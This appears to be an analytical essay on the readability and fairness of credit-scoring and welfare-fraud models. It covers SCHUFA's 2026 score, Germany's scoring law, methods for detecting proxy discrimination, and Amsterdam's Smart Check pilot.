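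In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) question how useful such explanations are to the people who receive them. They argue that the explanations rely on assumptions, among them that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that the feature matters only for this decision, and that the model will stay the same. An applicant who is told that her oldest card is too new can only wait, and the lender may have replaced the scorecard by the time the card is old enough. If she uses too much of her credit limit, she could apply for another card to raise her total limit, but the application itself might lower her score.

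### When a score is one of the features

Some models take another model's score as an input. The home-equity data that FICO released for its 2018 competition include a consolidated risk estimate from credit bureaus, alongside fields such as late payments and inquiries. Sudjianto and Burakov left out this estimate and used the other 21 fields, so their results don't show what effect including it would have.

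A small example can show the effect on a readable model. Suppose a bureau calculates a score B = 700 − 20L − 2U, where L is the number of late payments and U is the percentage of available credit in use. A lender then uses the model S = B − U. Anyone can read the lender's model, and it seems to deduct one point for each percentage point of credit used and nothing for late payments. Putting the bureau's formula into it gives

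S = 700 − 20L − 3U.

Each percentage point actually lowers the score by three points, and each late payment lowers it by 20. If the bureau keeps its formula secret, nobody outside the bureau can work this out. The lender's model is simple, but part of it is a black box, so a rejected applicant might be told only that her external risk estimate was too low.

This weakens one piece of evidence for readable models. They performed as well as black boxes in FICO's competition, but if an entrant kept the bureau estimate, some of that accuracy may have come from a model that nobody could read. Leaving out the estimate would be a fairer test of whether ordinary features are enough.

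German banks also use a score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, alongside other data in their credit checks. SCHUFA recently made this score much easier to read.

### Germany's twelve criteria

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a score based on twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The score runs from 100 to 999. Consumers can see the points for each criterion and add them up, and SCHUFA calls the score the first "completely transparent" credit score in the world. Businesses see the same number, though many still use the older scores, which will remain available until the end of 2028.

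This is an improvement for people whose banks use the score as a feature, because they can now see how it is calculated. SCHUFA also says that the new score predicts well and that its corporate customers' tests confirm this. If so, the score supports Rudin's argument that simple models can be accurate enough, but Huertas gives no accuracy figures.

Several of the criteria measure how long something has lasted. SCHUFA's pages on the oldest credit card, the oldest bank contract and the current address give these points:

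| Criterion | Without one | When new | After ten years | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit card | 24 | 0 | 74 | 81, from 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 18 | 0 | 49 | 69, from 20 years |
| Time at current address | – | 0 | 63 | 94, from 20 years |

SCHUFA states in Biallo (2026), a German consumer-finance publication, that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria. But someone who gets a first credit card and a current account with an overdraft at 18 can't earn the maximum points for the card until 33 or for the account until 38. At 22, that person will have at least 68 fewer points on these two criteria than a 40-year-old who also got both at 18 and has managed money in the same way.

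The three criteria in the table are worth up to 244 points. By comparison, SCHUFA gives 264 points to people with no payment default on file and 100 to those who have just settled one, a difference of 164.

Young people therefore lose points even though age isn't an input. The points may still be justified. A long record gives more evidence of how someone handles credit, and SCHUFA says that, in its statistics, people who have moved recently have a higher risk of payment difficulties. It also expects the new score to improve faster when people pay reliably, which could help the young. But SCHUFA's pages on these criteria don't give the default rates behind the points, so a reader can't check whether the last step for credit cards should come at 15 years or at 10. Measuring how closely the criteria track age would require a separate test on people's data.

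The points also show why it can be hard to act on a stated reason. Someone with no credit card and no bank contract gets 24 + 18 = 42 points on these two criteria. If she takes out a credit card to build a record, it also counts as her first bank contract, and she drops to 0. After six months she has 17 points and after a year 35, still fewer than when she started. SCHUFA says this is because people without a card pose no credit risk. Because the formula is public, she can find this out before she applies.

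A company can report a payment default if, among other conditions, the customer hasn't disputed the debt and hasn't paid it after two written reminders. A person who always pays after the first reminder can therefore keep all 264 points for this criterion. For someone who has settled a default, the points rise to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA doesn't list different points for large and small debts, and it doesn't calculate a score while a default remains unpaid.

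### What consumers complained about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report that the federation of German consumer organisations published in June, describes complaints that local advice centres received between March and May. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated ordinary facts of life at his age as risk factors. A man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts had a score of 695 and felt that it harmed him. None of the twelve criteria measures savings. Others had lost points after moving house or switching to a cheaper provider.

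The score rewards long-held credit cards, but according to Expatica, a guide for foreigners, it also gives up to 61 points for having no current instalment loans. One person's complaint that people do better the longer they live on credit is therefore only partly fair.

The federation cautions that advisers wrote up especially striking cases, which can't show how common such problems are. By SCHUFA's own figures, 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, which suggests that most noticed little change. The figures Huertas reports don't include the ages of those who moved down.

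Some people complained that they couldn't find out why their score had fallen, even though they could look up the new criteria. They could explain the new score by adding up the points, but to explain the change they would also have needed the formula for the old score, which used about 250 data points in a different way.

In its published reply to the most common criticisms, which vzbv cites, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions to the complaint about switching contracts. The difficulty is partly data protection, because SCHUFA may not be allowed to keep using data about a contract indefinitely after it ends. A customer who closes a twenty-year-old account could then lose the points for its age. In that case, "age of the oldest bank contract" would measure the age of the oldest contract that SCHUFA may still count.

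### What the new scoring law changes

According to iff (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, a German law on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. The law, published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), forbids creating creditworthiness scores from certain data, including age, sex, name, social-media data, address data, payments into and out of bank accounts, and especially sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. Any other personal data used must have a demonstrable statistical link to the behaviour that the score predicts.

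The law regulates a score's inputs, an approach that Gillis criticises. It forbids a score from using a person's age but doesn't mention the age of her credit card, which the score can use if it helps predict whether she will pay.

The ban on address data is harder to reconcile with SCHUFA's scorecard. In July 2026, SCHUFA's website still listed up to 94 points for time at the current address. The law doesn't specify whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address, but that seems the natural reading, since a bureau has to store the address to calculate the time spent there.

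Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected to a draft of the law, arguing that a complete ban on address and account data would endanger established methods of fraud prevention and harm consumers. Parliament kept both bans. Gillis's argument that records of rent payments could help people with little credit history gives some support to Bitkom's point about consumers. A German score can't use bank account payments, so a 22-year-old who has paid her rent on time for four years can't use her account records to make up for having a new credit card. The ban protects her privacy but may leave the score more dependent on the length of her credit history.

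The law also requires the company that creates a score to tell people, on request, what data and criteria it used, the relative weight of the most influential criteria, how meaningful the score is and who received it. If a lender refuses a loan because of a bureau's information, it must tell the applicant what information it received and which categories of data it considered. These duties don't require anyone to tell the applicant how the developer defined default, which variables it rejected or what the applicant's points would have been with different bins.

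## Whether inspection can find a stand-in for a protected attribute

A German credit score gives points for an old credit card. Some of those points may reflect how the borrower handles credit and some that she is older, but the scorecard shows only their total.

### How an omitted attribute gets into the other weights

Suppose an outcome y depends on a feature x and a protected attribute g:

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂g + e,

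where e is random error unrelated to x and g. If a developer leaves out g and fits a line to x alone, the weight on x is Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Putting the equation for y into this gives

Cov(x, b₀ + b₁x + b₂g + e)/Var(x) = b₁ + b₂ × Cov(x, g)/Var(x).

The weight on x is now the effect of x plus part of the effect of g. The weight on wheezing changed for the same reason when asthma was missing from the pneumonia model.

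Take a lender that predicts default from whether a borrower lives in a certain district (x = 1 inside, 0 outside). Its records are biased against one group, perhaps because staff were quicker to report that group's late payments. The recorded risk is 0.10 + 0.05x + 0.10g, but the real risk is only 0.10 + 0.05x. The group makes up 70% of people inside the district and 20% of people outside. (The numbers are invented.)

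For a yes/no feature, Cov(x, g)/Var(x) is the difference between those two shares, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The weight on the district is therefore 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the full model without g is 0.12 + 0.10x.

| Borrower | Real risk | Recorded risk | Prediction without g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group member, inside | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Other person, inside | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Group member, outside | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
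| Other person, outside | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Everyone in the district pays for the bias against the group, including the 30% who don't belong to it.

Half of the district's weight comes from the biased records, and nothing in the model shows this. A second lender, whose records are accurate and whose district really adds 0.10 to the risk, could end up with exactly the same model.

*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) shows with real mortgage data that a model that isn't given group membership can still reproduce past bias through the weights it puts on other variables.

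### Fitting with the attribute, then holding it constant

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose including the protected attribute g when fitting the model, so that the other weights don't absorb its effect, and then giving everyone the same value of g when making predictions. They illustrate the method with data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers. They say it removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than banning the contentious variables.

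In the district example, fitting with g recovers 0.10 + 0.05x + 0.10g. If half of all borrowers live in the district, 45% of borrowers belong to the group, so the lender could set g to 0.45 for everyone. The model becomes 0.145 + 0.05x, and living in the district adds only its real 0.05. Predictions are still 0.045 too high because their average still matches the biased records, but the excess is now the same for everyone.

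*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie) distinguishes the direct effect of using race from the proxy effect of using features that correlate with it. Leaving out g removes only the direct effect, but holding g constant removes both without requiring the lender to know a new applicant's group.

The repair can't remove every bias. If the records exaggerated defaults for everyone in the district, regardless of group, the exaggeration would be part of b₁ and the repair would leave it in place.

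Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, raises a different objection: the method assumes that the fitted model has correctly separated the effect of g from the effects of everything else. She predicted loan defaults from American mortgage data and German credit data with a lasso, a kind of regression that minimises

(squared prediction error) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights).

The second term makes the lasso drop features that add little. Gillis found that the lasso selected the protected attributes inconsistently and gave them varying weights. When she assigned everyone the same race or sex, the different versions of the model produced meaningfully different outcomes and different gaps between groups. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), an earlier abstract on the same method, reports that even small amounts of noise changed which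 variables the lasso selected.

In the district example, if the lasso keeps g and drops the district, everyone gets the same prediction once g is held constant. If it instead keeps the district and drops g, there is no g to hold constant, and the district may again carry much of the biased weight. When the two features are closely correlated, both versions predict recorded defaults about equally well, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either.

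This objection to the repair is strong for algorithms that select their own features, but weaker for an ordinary regression with a dozen features and many thousands of borrowers. With two features whose correlation is r, the correlation multiplies the uncertainty in each weight by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 1.15 when r = 0.5 and 3.2 when r = 0.95. A large lender could often offset this increase with more data. But the lender has to put g in the model and keep it there, even if g adds little accuracy.

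### What counts as a proxy

People who condemn proxy discrimination mean different things by it. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveys earlier definitions and finds that some depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

In the example, the district has some proxy capacity under any model, because the group makes up 70% of residents there and 20% elsewhere. The lender's model also has proxy use, because it gives the district a weight of 0.10.

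A proxy can also consist of several features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) follows earlier legal work by Weerts and colleagues in distinguishing single features that reveal a protected attribute from sets of features that reveal it together. Suppose x₁ = g + n and x₂ = g − n, where g is the protected attribute and n is noise that is unrelated to g and has the same variance. Each feature has a squared correlation of only 0.5 with g, but x₁ + x₂ = 2g, so a score that weights them equally depends only on g.

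A causal definition, which Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, is much narrower. Under this definition, a feature is a proxy if it is associated with the protected attribute and predicts the outcome *only* through that association. Among people in the same group, the feature would then not help a lender predict default, so b₁ = 0 in the regression.

The district isn't a proxy by this definition, because b₁ is 0.05, even though half of its weight in the model without g comes from the group. A feature with a tiny effect of its own wouldn't count as a proxy either, however much of its weight came from the group. The definition therefore works well for pure substitutes for race and badly for mixed cases, which are probably more common.

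Sharma objects that under this definition the same feature can be a proxy in one model and not in another. That variation seems reasonable to me, since an address is relevant to flood insurance and usually irrelevant to a job application. A more serious difficulty is that checking whether b₁ is zero requires data on g and trustworthy records of the outcome.

Some researchers go further and use a diagram of what causes what in the world to trace how the protected attribute affects the prediction. Someone has to supply that diagram, and people who disagree about discrimination may well disagree about which causes it should show.

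### Searching inside a model for proxy use

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues need no such diagram because they look for causes only inside the model. They ask whether some part of the calculation is closely associated with the protected attribute and whether changing that part would change the decision.

An example with imaginary banks shows why one has to look inside a model. The banks are in a city with two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones.

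- One bank lends only in the white zip codes.
- Another lends in one white and one Black zip code.
- A third favours the white zip codes but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline.

The zip code could serve equally well as a proxy for race in all three cases. The second bank doesn't use what the zip code reveals about race. The third does, but it has arranged its offers so that they don't correlate with race, and a regulator who compared only offers would find nothing wrong. This is a good reason to inspect models as well as test outcomes, although a regulator could also catch the third bank by counting the loans people took out.

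To search a model, Datta and colleagues split it into a part and a remainder in every way that their method allows. If X is the result of the part and Z is the protected attribute, the strength of the association is

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z).

H measures uncertainty, so H(X|Z) is how uncertain X remains once Z is known. The result is 1 if X and Z each determine the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Prediction has to work in both directions because, with enough features, almost any model's inputs will predict race. Zip code predicts race, for example, but knowing someone's race doesn't tell you their particular zip code. Whether someone lives in a predominantly Black zip code matches race much more closely.

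A part's influence is the chance that the decision changes if the tester replaces the part's result with its result for another randomly chosen person. A part counts as proxy use if its association and influence both exceed chosen thresholds. A person then has to judge whether that use is acceptable.

Datta and colleagues removed gender from a census dataset of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree on the rest, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. The question at the top of the tree was about relationship status, which in this dataset includes the values "husband" and "wife". Anyone reading the tree might have spotted that relationship status was standing in for gender.

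The software repaired the tree by replacing a question about education, further down one branch, with a constant. The relationship question stayed at the top but had much less influence. Someone who judged the repaired tree by its feature names would still see the suspicious question and might not realise the tree had improved.

Other cases were harder to see. The researchers rebuilt the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about exams that 118 firefighters took in New Haven. The whole rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its branches for promotion to lieutenant and captain had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. These associations are small, but in these data every candidate who qualified under the lieutenant branch was non-minority. Combining the two branches partly concealed the link with race.

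In a Japanese dataset of 125 credit applicants, one of the experts' original rules rejected unemployed, unmarried women. After the researchers removed gender and trained a decision tree, the tree's decisions had an association with gender of only 0.005, but its top question, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. A lender could defend that question as relevant to repayment, so someone who finds the proxy would still have to decide whether the lender may use it.

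The method has an awkward feature, which Datta and colleagues prove is unavoidable. They list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have:

- using the protected attribute itself counts
- replacing it with a perfect predictor still counts
- adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference
- a model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute has no proxy use.

No definition based only on how inputs map to outputs can satisfy all four requirements, because a proxy can cancel out when the model's steps are combined. The proposed definition therefore depends on how the model is written. Of two models that make identical decisions about everyone, one can be found to use a proxy and the other not, which will be hard to explain to a court.

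Their software also examines one expression at a time, so it can miss a set of weak proxies that are influential together. It isn't designed to handle models deliberately written to evade it.

### Proxies spread across many features

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, deal with combined proxies in linear models, the kind that people usually consider easiest to read. For a model β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, they consider every component

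P = α₁β₁x₁ + … + αₙβₙxₙ, with each α between 0 and 1.

A component can therefore include all of one feature's contribution, half of another's and none of a third's. Its association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance, Var(P), divided by the variance of the whole score. An optimisation program searches for the most influential component above a chosen level of association. Finding that component exactly can be difficult. A faster version can guarantee that a model contains no proxy above the thresholds, though it also raises some false alarms.

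The researchers tested two models related to policing. The first was Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model itself, so they fitted a linear model to its scores for 290,085 people, using the same eight inputs. The linear model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores.

The test found only weak proxies for race. No component with an association with race of at least 0.05 had an influence above 0.01. When gang membership was treated as a legitimate input, every remaining proxy had an association below 0.033. These results are reassuring about the linear copy, but the 20% of the variation that the copy misses could contain other proxies. The test also can't show whether the police had recorded gang membership fairly.

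The second model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 census and police variables, after the researchers had removed those that directly measured race. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of the population. The strongest association between any single feature and this attribute was 0.73. A combination of 58 features had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. A reader would not find that combination by inspecting the 90 coefficients, even though each one is clear.

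The predictions had an association of 0.65 with race, compared with 0.48 for the actual crime rates. Yeom and colleagues say that the model amplified the bias, but this comparison doesn't show that the racial gap grew. Predictions leave out much of the random variation in crime rates, which by itself raises the correlation.

Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied 14.5 times as much as the whole score, but other features cancelled most of that variation. Large cancelling terms are common in regressions with closely related features, and I doubt that they always indicate discrimination. If one feature raises a group's scores and another lowers them by the same amount, both can meet the definition of a strong proxy even though the model treats the groups alike on average. I would treat such a result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof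 of discrimination.

### Measuring what one feature reveals

Sharma's framework, from November 2026, tests proxy capacity without examining the model. It divides a feature's values into regions and finds the one with the largest share of people from a protected group. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T.

A fixed threshold would be unfair to small groups. If T were always 95%, a feature would have to raise the odds of membership 19-fold for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614-fold for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma instead fixes the factor B by which the odds must rise. If the group's share of the population is π, the threshold is

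T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19 and a group of 20%, T is about 83%.

Looking for the region where a feature best reveals group membership catches proxies that averages miss. In one simulation of 10,000 people, a group made up 20% of the population but about 91% of the people in one narrow range of a feature. That range was in the middle of the feature's values, so the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02. A flexible model could still use the range to single out the group.

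On the same census dataset that Datta and colleagues used, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It also flagged birth in the Philippines as a proxy for Asian and Pacific Islander, since 95% of the people born there belonged to that group. Mutual information, a common measure of association, gave a higher score to birth in the United States because so few people born there belonged to the group. The test flagged no value as a proxy for white, for which the threshold was 99%.

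The district in the lender example would pass. The odds of group membership are 0.7/0.3 in the district and 0.45/0.55 overall, so living there raises them by a factor of about 2.9, far below 19. Yet half of the district's weight came from the group. A feature with modest capacity can carry a lot of bias if its weight in the model is large enough, and a test that doesn't examine the model can't detect this.

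The choice of B can determine whether a feature counts as a proxy. In a second dataset, on Californians' incomes in 2018, Sharma lowered B from 19 to 3. Education then counted as a proxy for people recorded as "some other race", because they were overrepresented among people without a high-school diploma. The estimated factor was 3.2, so education would not have counted as a proxy at B = 19.

Sharma also proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. An algorithm learns to correct each person's value, using the other features, so that no region of the adjusted feature reveals too much about the protected attribute. Deleting education lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting it with a neural network avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss, depending on the strength of the corrections.

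This adjustment makes the model harder to read. The feature would still be called education, but its value would be a person's level of education plus the output of a neural network or a large set of decision trees. A rejected applicant could neither recognise that value nor check it.

The test also covers only single features, as Sharma acknowledges. The adjustment relies on other features that together reveal the group, and those features stay in the model. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The data are all simulated or public and include no loan records, so the framework still needs an independent test on real credit models.

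### How American lenders vet their variables

In practice, lenders use simpler methods. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the non-profit Upturn and other institutions, is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors.

Most firms start by reading the list of variables for protected attributes and obvious proxies. They also ask whether each variable is intuitively related to creditworthiness, and may then check which variables are highly correlated with a protected attribute. A former regulator described lists of green, yellow and red variables. Green variables have a clear connection to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are forbidden.

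This should catch "husband" and "wife". It is much less likely to catch a narrow range like the one in Sharma's simulation, where the correlation is close to zero, or a combination of 58 acceptable variables.

If a riskier model produces a large gap between groups, many firms look for a less discriminatory version. The main method participants described was "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one variable, retrain the model and check the gap again. One engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works. The results on combined proxies support that view. In the crime model, exempting any one variable made little difference, and in Gillis's mortgage simulation, a gap remained even after she removed ten variables along with race.

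A few firms train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform nearly as well as the best one.

Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build the models, so that nobody can accuse them of using it. Some developers can't see the results of the fairness tests either. One engineer said developers would be told to change a model without knowing how. This separation helps lenders show that race was never an input, but it also makes it harder to find out whether other inputs are standing in for it.

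Standard inputs in a simple formula can carry bias just as the district did, so familiar variables and a simple model aren't good reasons to skip testing. One lawyer's firm often didn't test ordinary regressions, or even some AI models, if they used standard credit data. The lawyer wasn't sure what the firm would change as a result of testing.

The interviews don't show how common each practice is. The researchers didn't speak to anyone from smaller lenders, and participants may have described their firms too favourably. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The review of variables is mainly a check for disparate treatment, which remains illegal, so lenders have more reason to keep it than to keep the tests of outcomes.

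### What a reader can establish without data on the protected attribute

Someone who has only the model can check whether the protected attribute is an input, and can recognise features that reveal it by definition, such as "wife". They can also see the maximum amount any one feature can change a score. If a feature can change the score by at most two points out of several hundred, it can't do much harm by itself, even if it reveals the protected attribute.

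To go further, she needs to know how the features differ between groups, but for an additive model she doesn't need anyone's individual record. In a linear model with weights w₁, …, wₚ, the gap between two groups' average scores is

w₁ × (difference in average x₁) + … + wₚ × (difference in average xₚ).

In the district example, if half of all borrowers live in the district, about 78% of group members do, compared with 27% of other people. The gap is 0.10 × (0.78 − 0.27), or about 0.05. An outsider could get these shares from a census if the borrowers resemble the population. A binned scorecard would require each group's share in every bin. For SCHUFA's criterion on how long someone has held a credit card, survey data broken down by age would be enough to estimate how many more points older people get on average.

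This is an advantage of readable models. If a black box combines features in complicated ways, group averages aren't enough, and the outsider would have to run the model on detailed records of people whose group she knows.

Lenders often don't have such records either, so they estimate race from surnames and addresses. These estimates blur the differences a test is meant to detect. Sharma gives the example of an estimator that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every member of a group and 0.1 to everyone else. A region where 95% of people belong to the group then appears to have only 86%. Testers can correct for this if they know the error rates, but the correction fails when the feature being tested is itself part of the estimate, as zip code often is.

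The outsider also can't tell from the gap of 0.05 what caused it. Half of it comes from the real risk of living in the district and half from the biased records, but she can't separate the two without data linking group membership to both the district and the recorded defaults. Even with those data, she would learn only that group members have a recorded risk 0.10 higher than their neighbours. To find out whether they really default more often or the staff were quicker to report them, she would have to investigate how the lender made its records.

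## What happened when readable welfare-fraud models were tested

Amsterdam had a readable model and could compare the model's mistakes across nationalities, which outsiders who study lenders can rarely do. In 2019, the city began designing the model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation, a choice caseworkers had been making. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators can request bank records and visit applicants' homes unannounced, yet more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

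### What a reader could see in Smart Check

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, it used 15 features, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives only the categories behind the 15 features: home address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. The Pulitzer Center article specifies three of the features: whether someone had applied for or received benefits before, the sum of their assets and the number of addresses on file.

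The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, the last because they might have been a proxy for ethnic background. The model's designers knew that other features could still be proxies. They had dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. The council still wanted the project stopped, and wrote in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

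The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) attributes bias in AI systems largely to sensitive inputs such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither, and someone who vetted its features the way American lenders vet theirs would have found little to object to. The number of addresses might differ between recent immigrants and other people, but neither the list of features nor the curve for that feature shows by how much.

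### The first test

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | People flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
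| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the fourth, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

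The measures disagree because the groups differ in the share of people who counted as needing an investigation. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate shows that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones needed none. The other 47% and 60% counted as "investigation-worthy", far more than the 7% or so of people caseworkers normally flagged. The table therefore describes an unusual set of cases, and the model wouldn't necessarily flag half of all non-Dutch applicants.

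Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This aim is defensible, but it doesn't give equal protection to people who have done nothing wrong. If the non-Dutch share fell to 13.70% and nothing else about the groups changed, 34% of the non-Dutch people who needed no investigation would still be flagged (13.70 ÷ 40.3), compared with 26% of the Dutch.

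If groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, it is mathematically impossible for a model that makes mistakes to have equal false positive rates, equal false discovery rates and equal rates of missed cases all at once. But a more accurate model can narrow the gaps between groups on several of these measures together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in stating that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

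In the recheck of applications, non-Dutch people were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch people, and men 14% more likely than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as those with a Western one. The city had also tested its caseworkers, who instead wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often. Nobody could have learned any of this from the 15 curves, because none of them shows nationality or gender.

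### Reweighting and the pilot

The city's data scientists kept the approach but changed how much each training case counted. In an invented example, suppose 60% of the non-Western cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, compared with 45% of the Western ones. If each investigation-worthy non-Western case counts as 5/6 of a case and each other non-Western case as 5/4, the weighted split is 50–50. Weights chosen the same way bring the Western cases to 50–50 too. A feature that predicts only nationality then no longer helps predict the label. Like Pope and Sydnor's method, reweighting uses the sensitive attribute in training but doesn't need it for new applicants.

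On the data the city had, balancing the model gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic wouldn't guarantee fairness to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

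During the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time its flags had consequences. The bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men to be.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to do better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both comparisons are uncertain because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old procedure during the pilot, so caseworkers' results had to come from another period.

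In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate, although the city had measured their own bias and not corrected it.

### How much the features explain

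Some of the 15 features must have carried information about nationality. If Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had shared the same mix of feature values, the model would have flagged equal shares of both, apart from chance. But reweighting doesn't change which features a model receives, so the feature list alone can't explain why the bias reversed.

As with a linear model, the city could calculate how much each of the model's terms contributes to the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale. It would do this by comparing each term's average value in the two groups. The totals of right and wrong flags that the city gave Lighthouse Reports don't contain these averages. If most of the gap came from the number of addresses, for example, the city could then check whether that feature predicts errors equally well within each nationality.

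The labels are a second possible cause. The city admitted that what counted as worth investigating was open to interpretation, and investigators may have been quicker to apply the label to non-Dutch people. To test this, the city could remove names and nationalities from old files, have several investigators label the same files again, and compare their labels with the originals.

The choice of training cases could have produced the same bias without any mislabelling. The model learned only from people who had already been selected for investigation. If caseworkers investigated Dutch people and women on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. The model would then have learned that features common among Dutch people and women indicate low risk, and it would have overestimated the risk for men and non-Dutch people. This fits both the caseworkers' mistakes and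 the model's first results, but it is only a hypothesis. Testing it requires investigating randomly chosen applications.

The threshold was probably too low, as Lighthouse Reports also concludes. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy. Suppose the share was half in the training data and 7% among ordinary applications. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. For ordinary applications, those odds are multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To be 56% sure that an ordinary application was investigation-worthy, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the training cases differed from ordinary applications only in the share that were investigation-worthy. The 7% is also only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true share could be different.

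A low threshold explains why the model flagged too many people. It explains the reversal only if the ranking of the groups changes with the threshold. The city could check this by using the pilot's scores and outcomes to recalculate each group's mistakes at every threshold. It could also run the original model on the same applications to see whether the reweighting had overcorrected.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise about one time in 13 even if the model's underlying error rates for men and women were equal. The real numbers may differ, but a few hundred mistakes are too few to measure small biases well, especially in subgroups such as Dutch mothers.

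Outsiders can do some of these checks without seeing anyone's file. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce how it had split the data into training and test cases.

### Three plain criteria at the student-grant agency

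DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used a much simpler profile from 2012 to 2023. Students who live away from their parents get about €200 a month more in grants (DutchNews.nl, 2024), and DUO wanted to find students who only pretended to have moved out. Its profile gave risk points for three things: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived close to their parents scored higher. The total ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more meant "high risk". Staff then decided whom to investigate.

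Anyone with the rules could calculate a score by hand. Yet the effect on students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for more than ten years, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that reviews algorithms.

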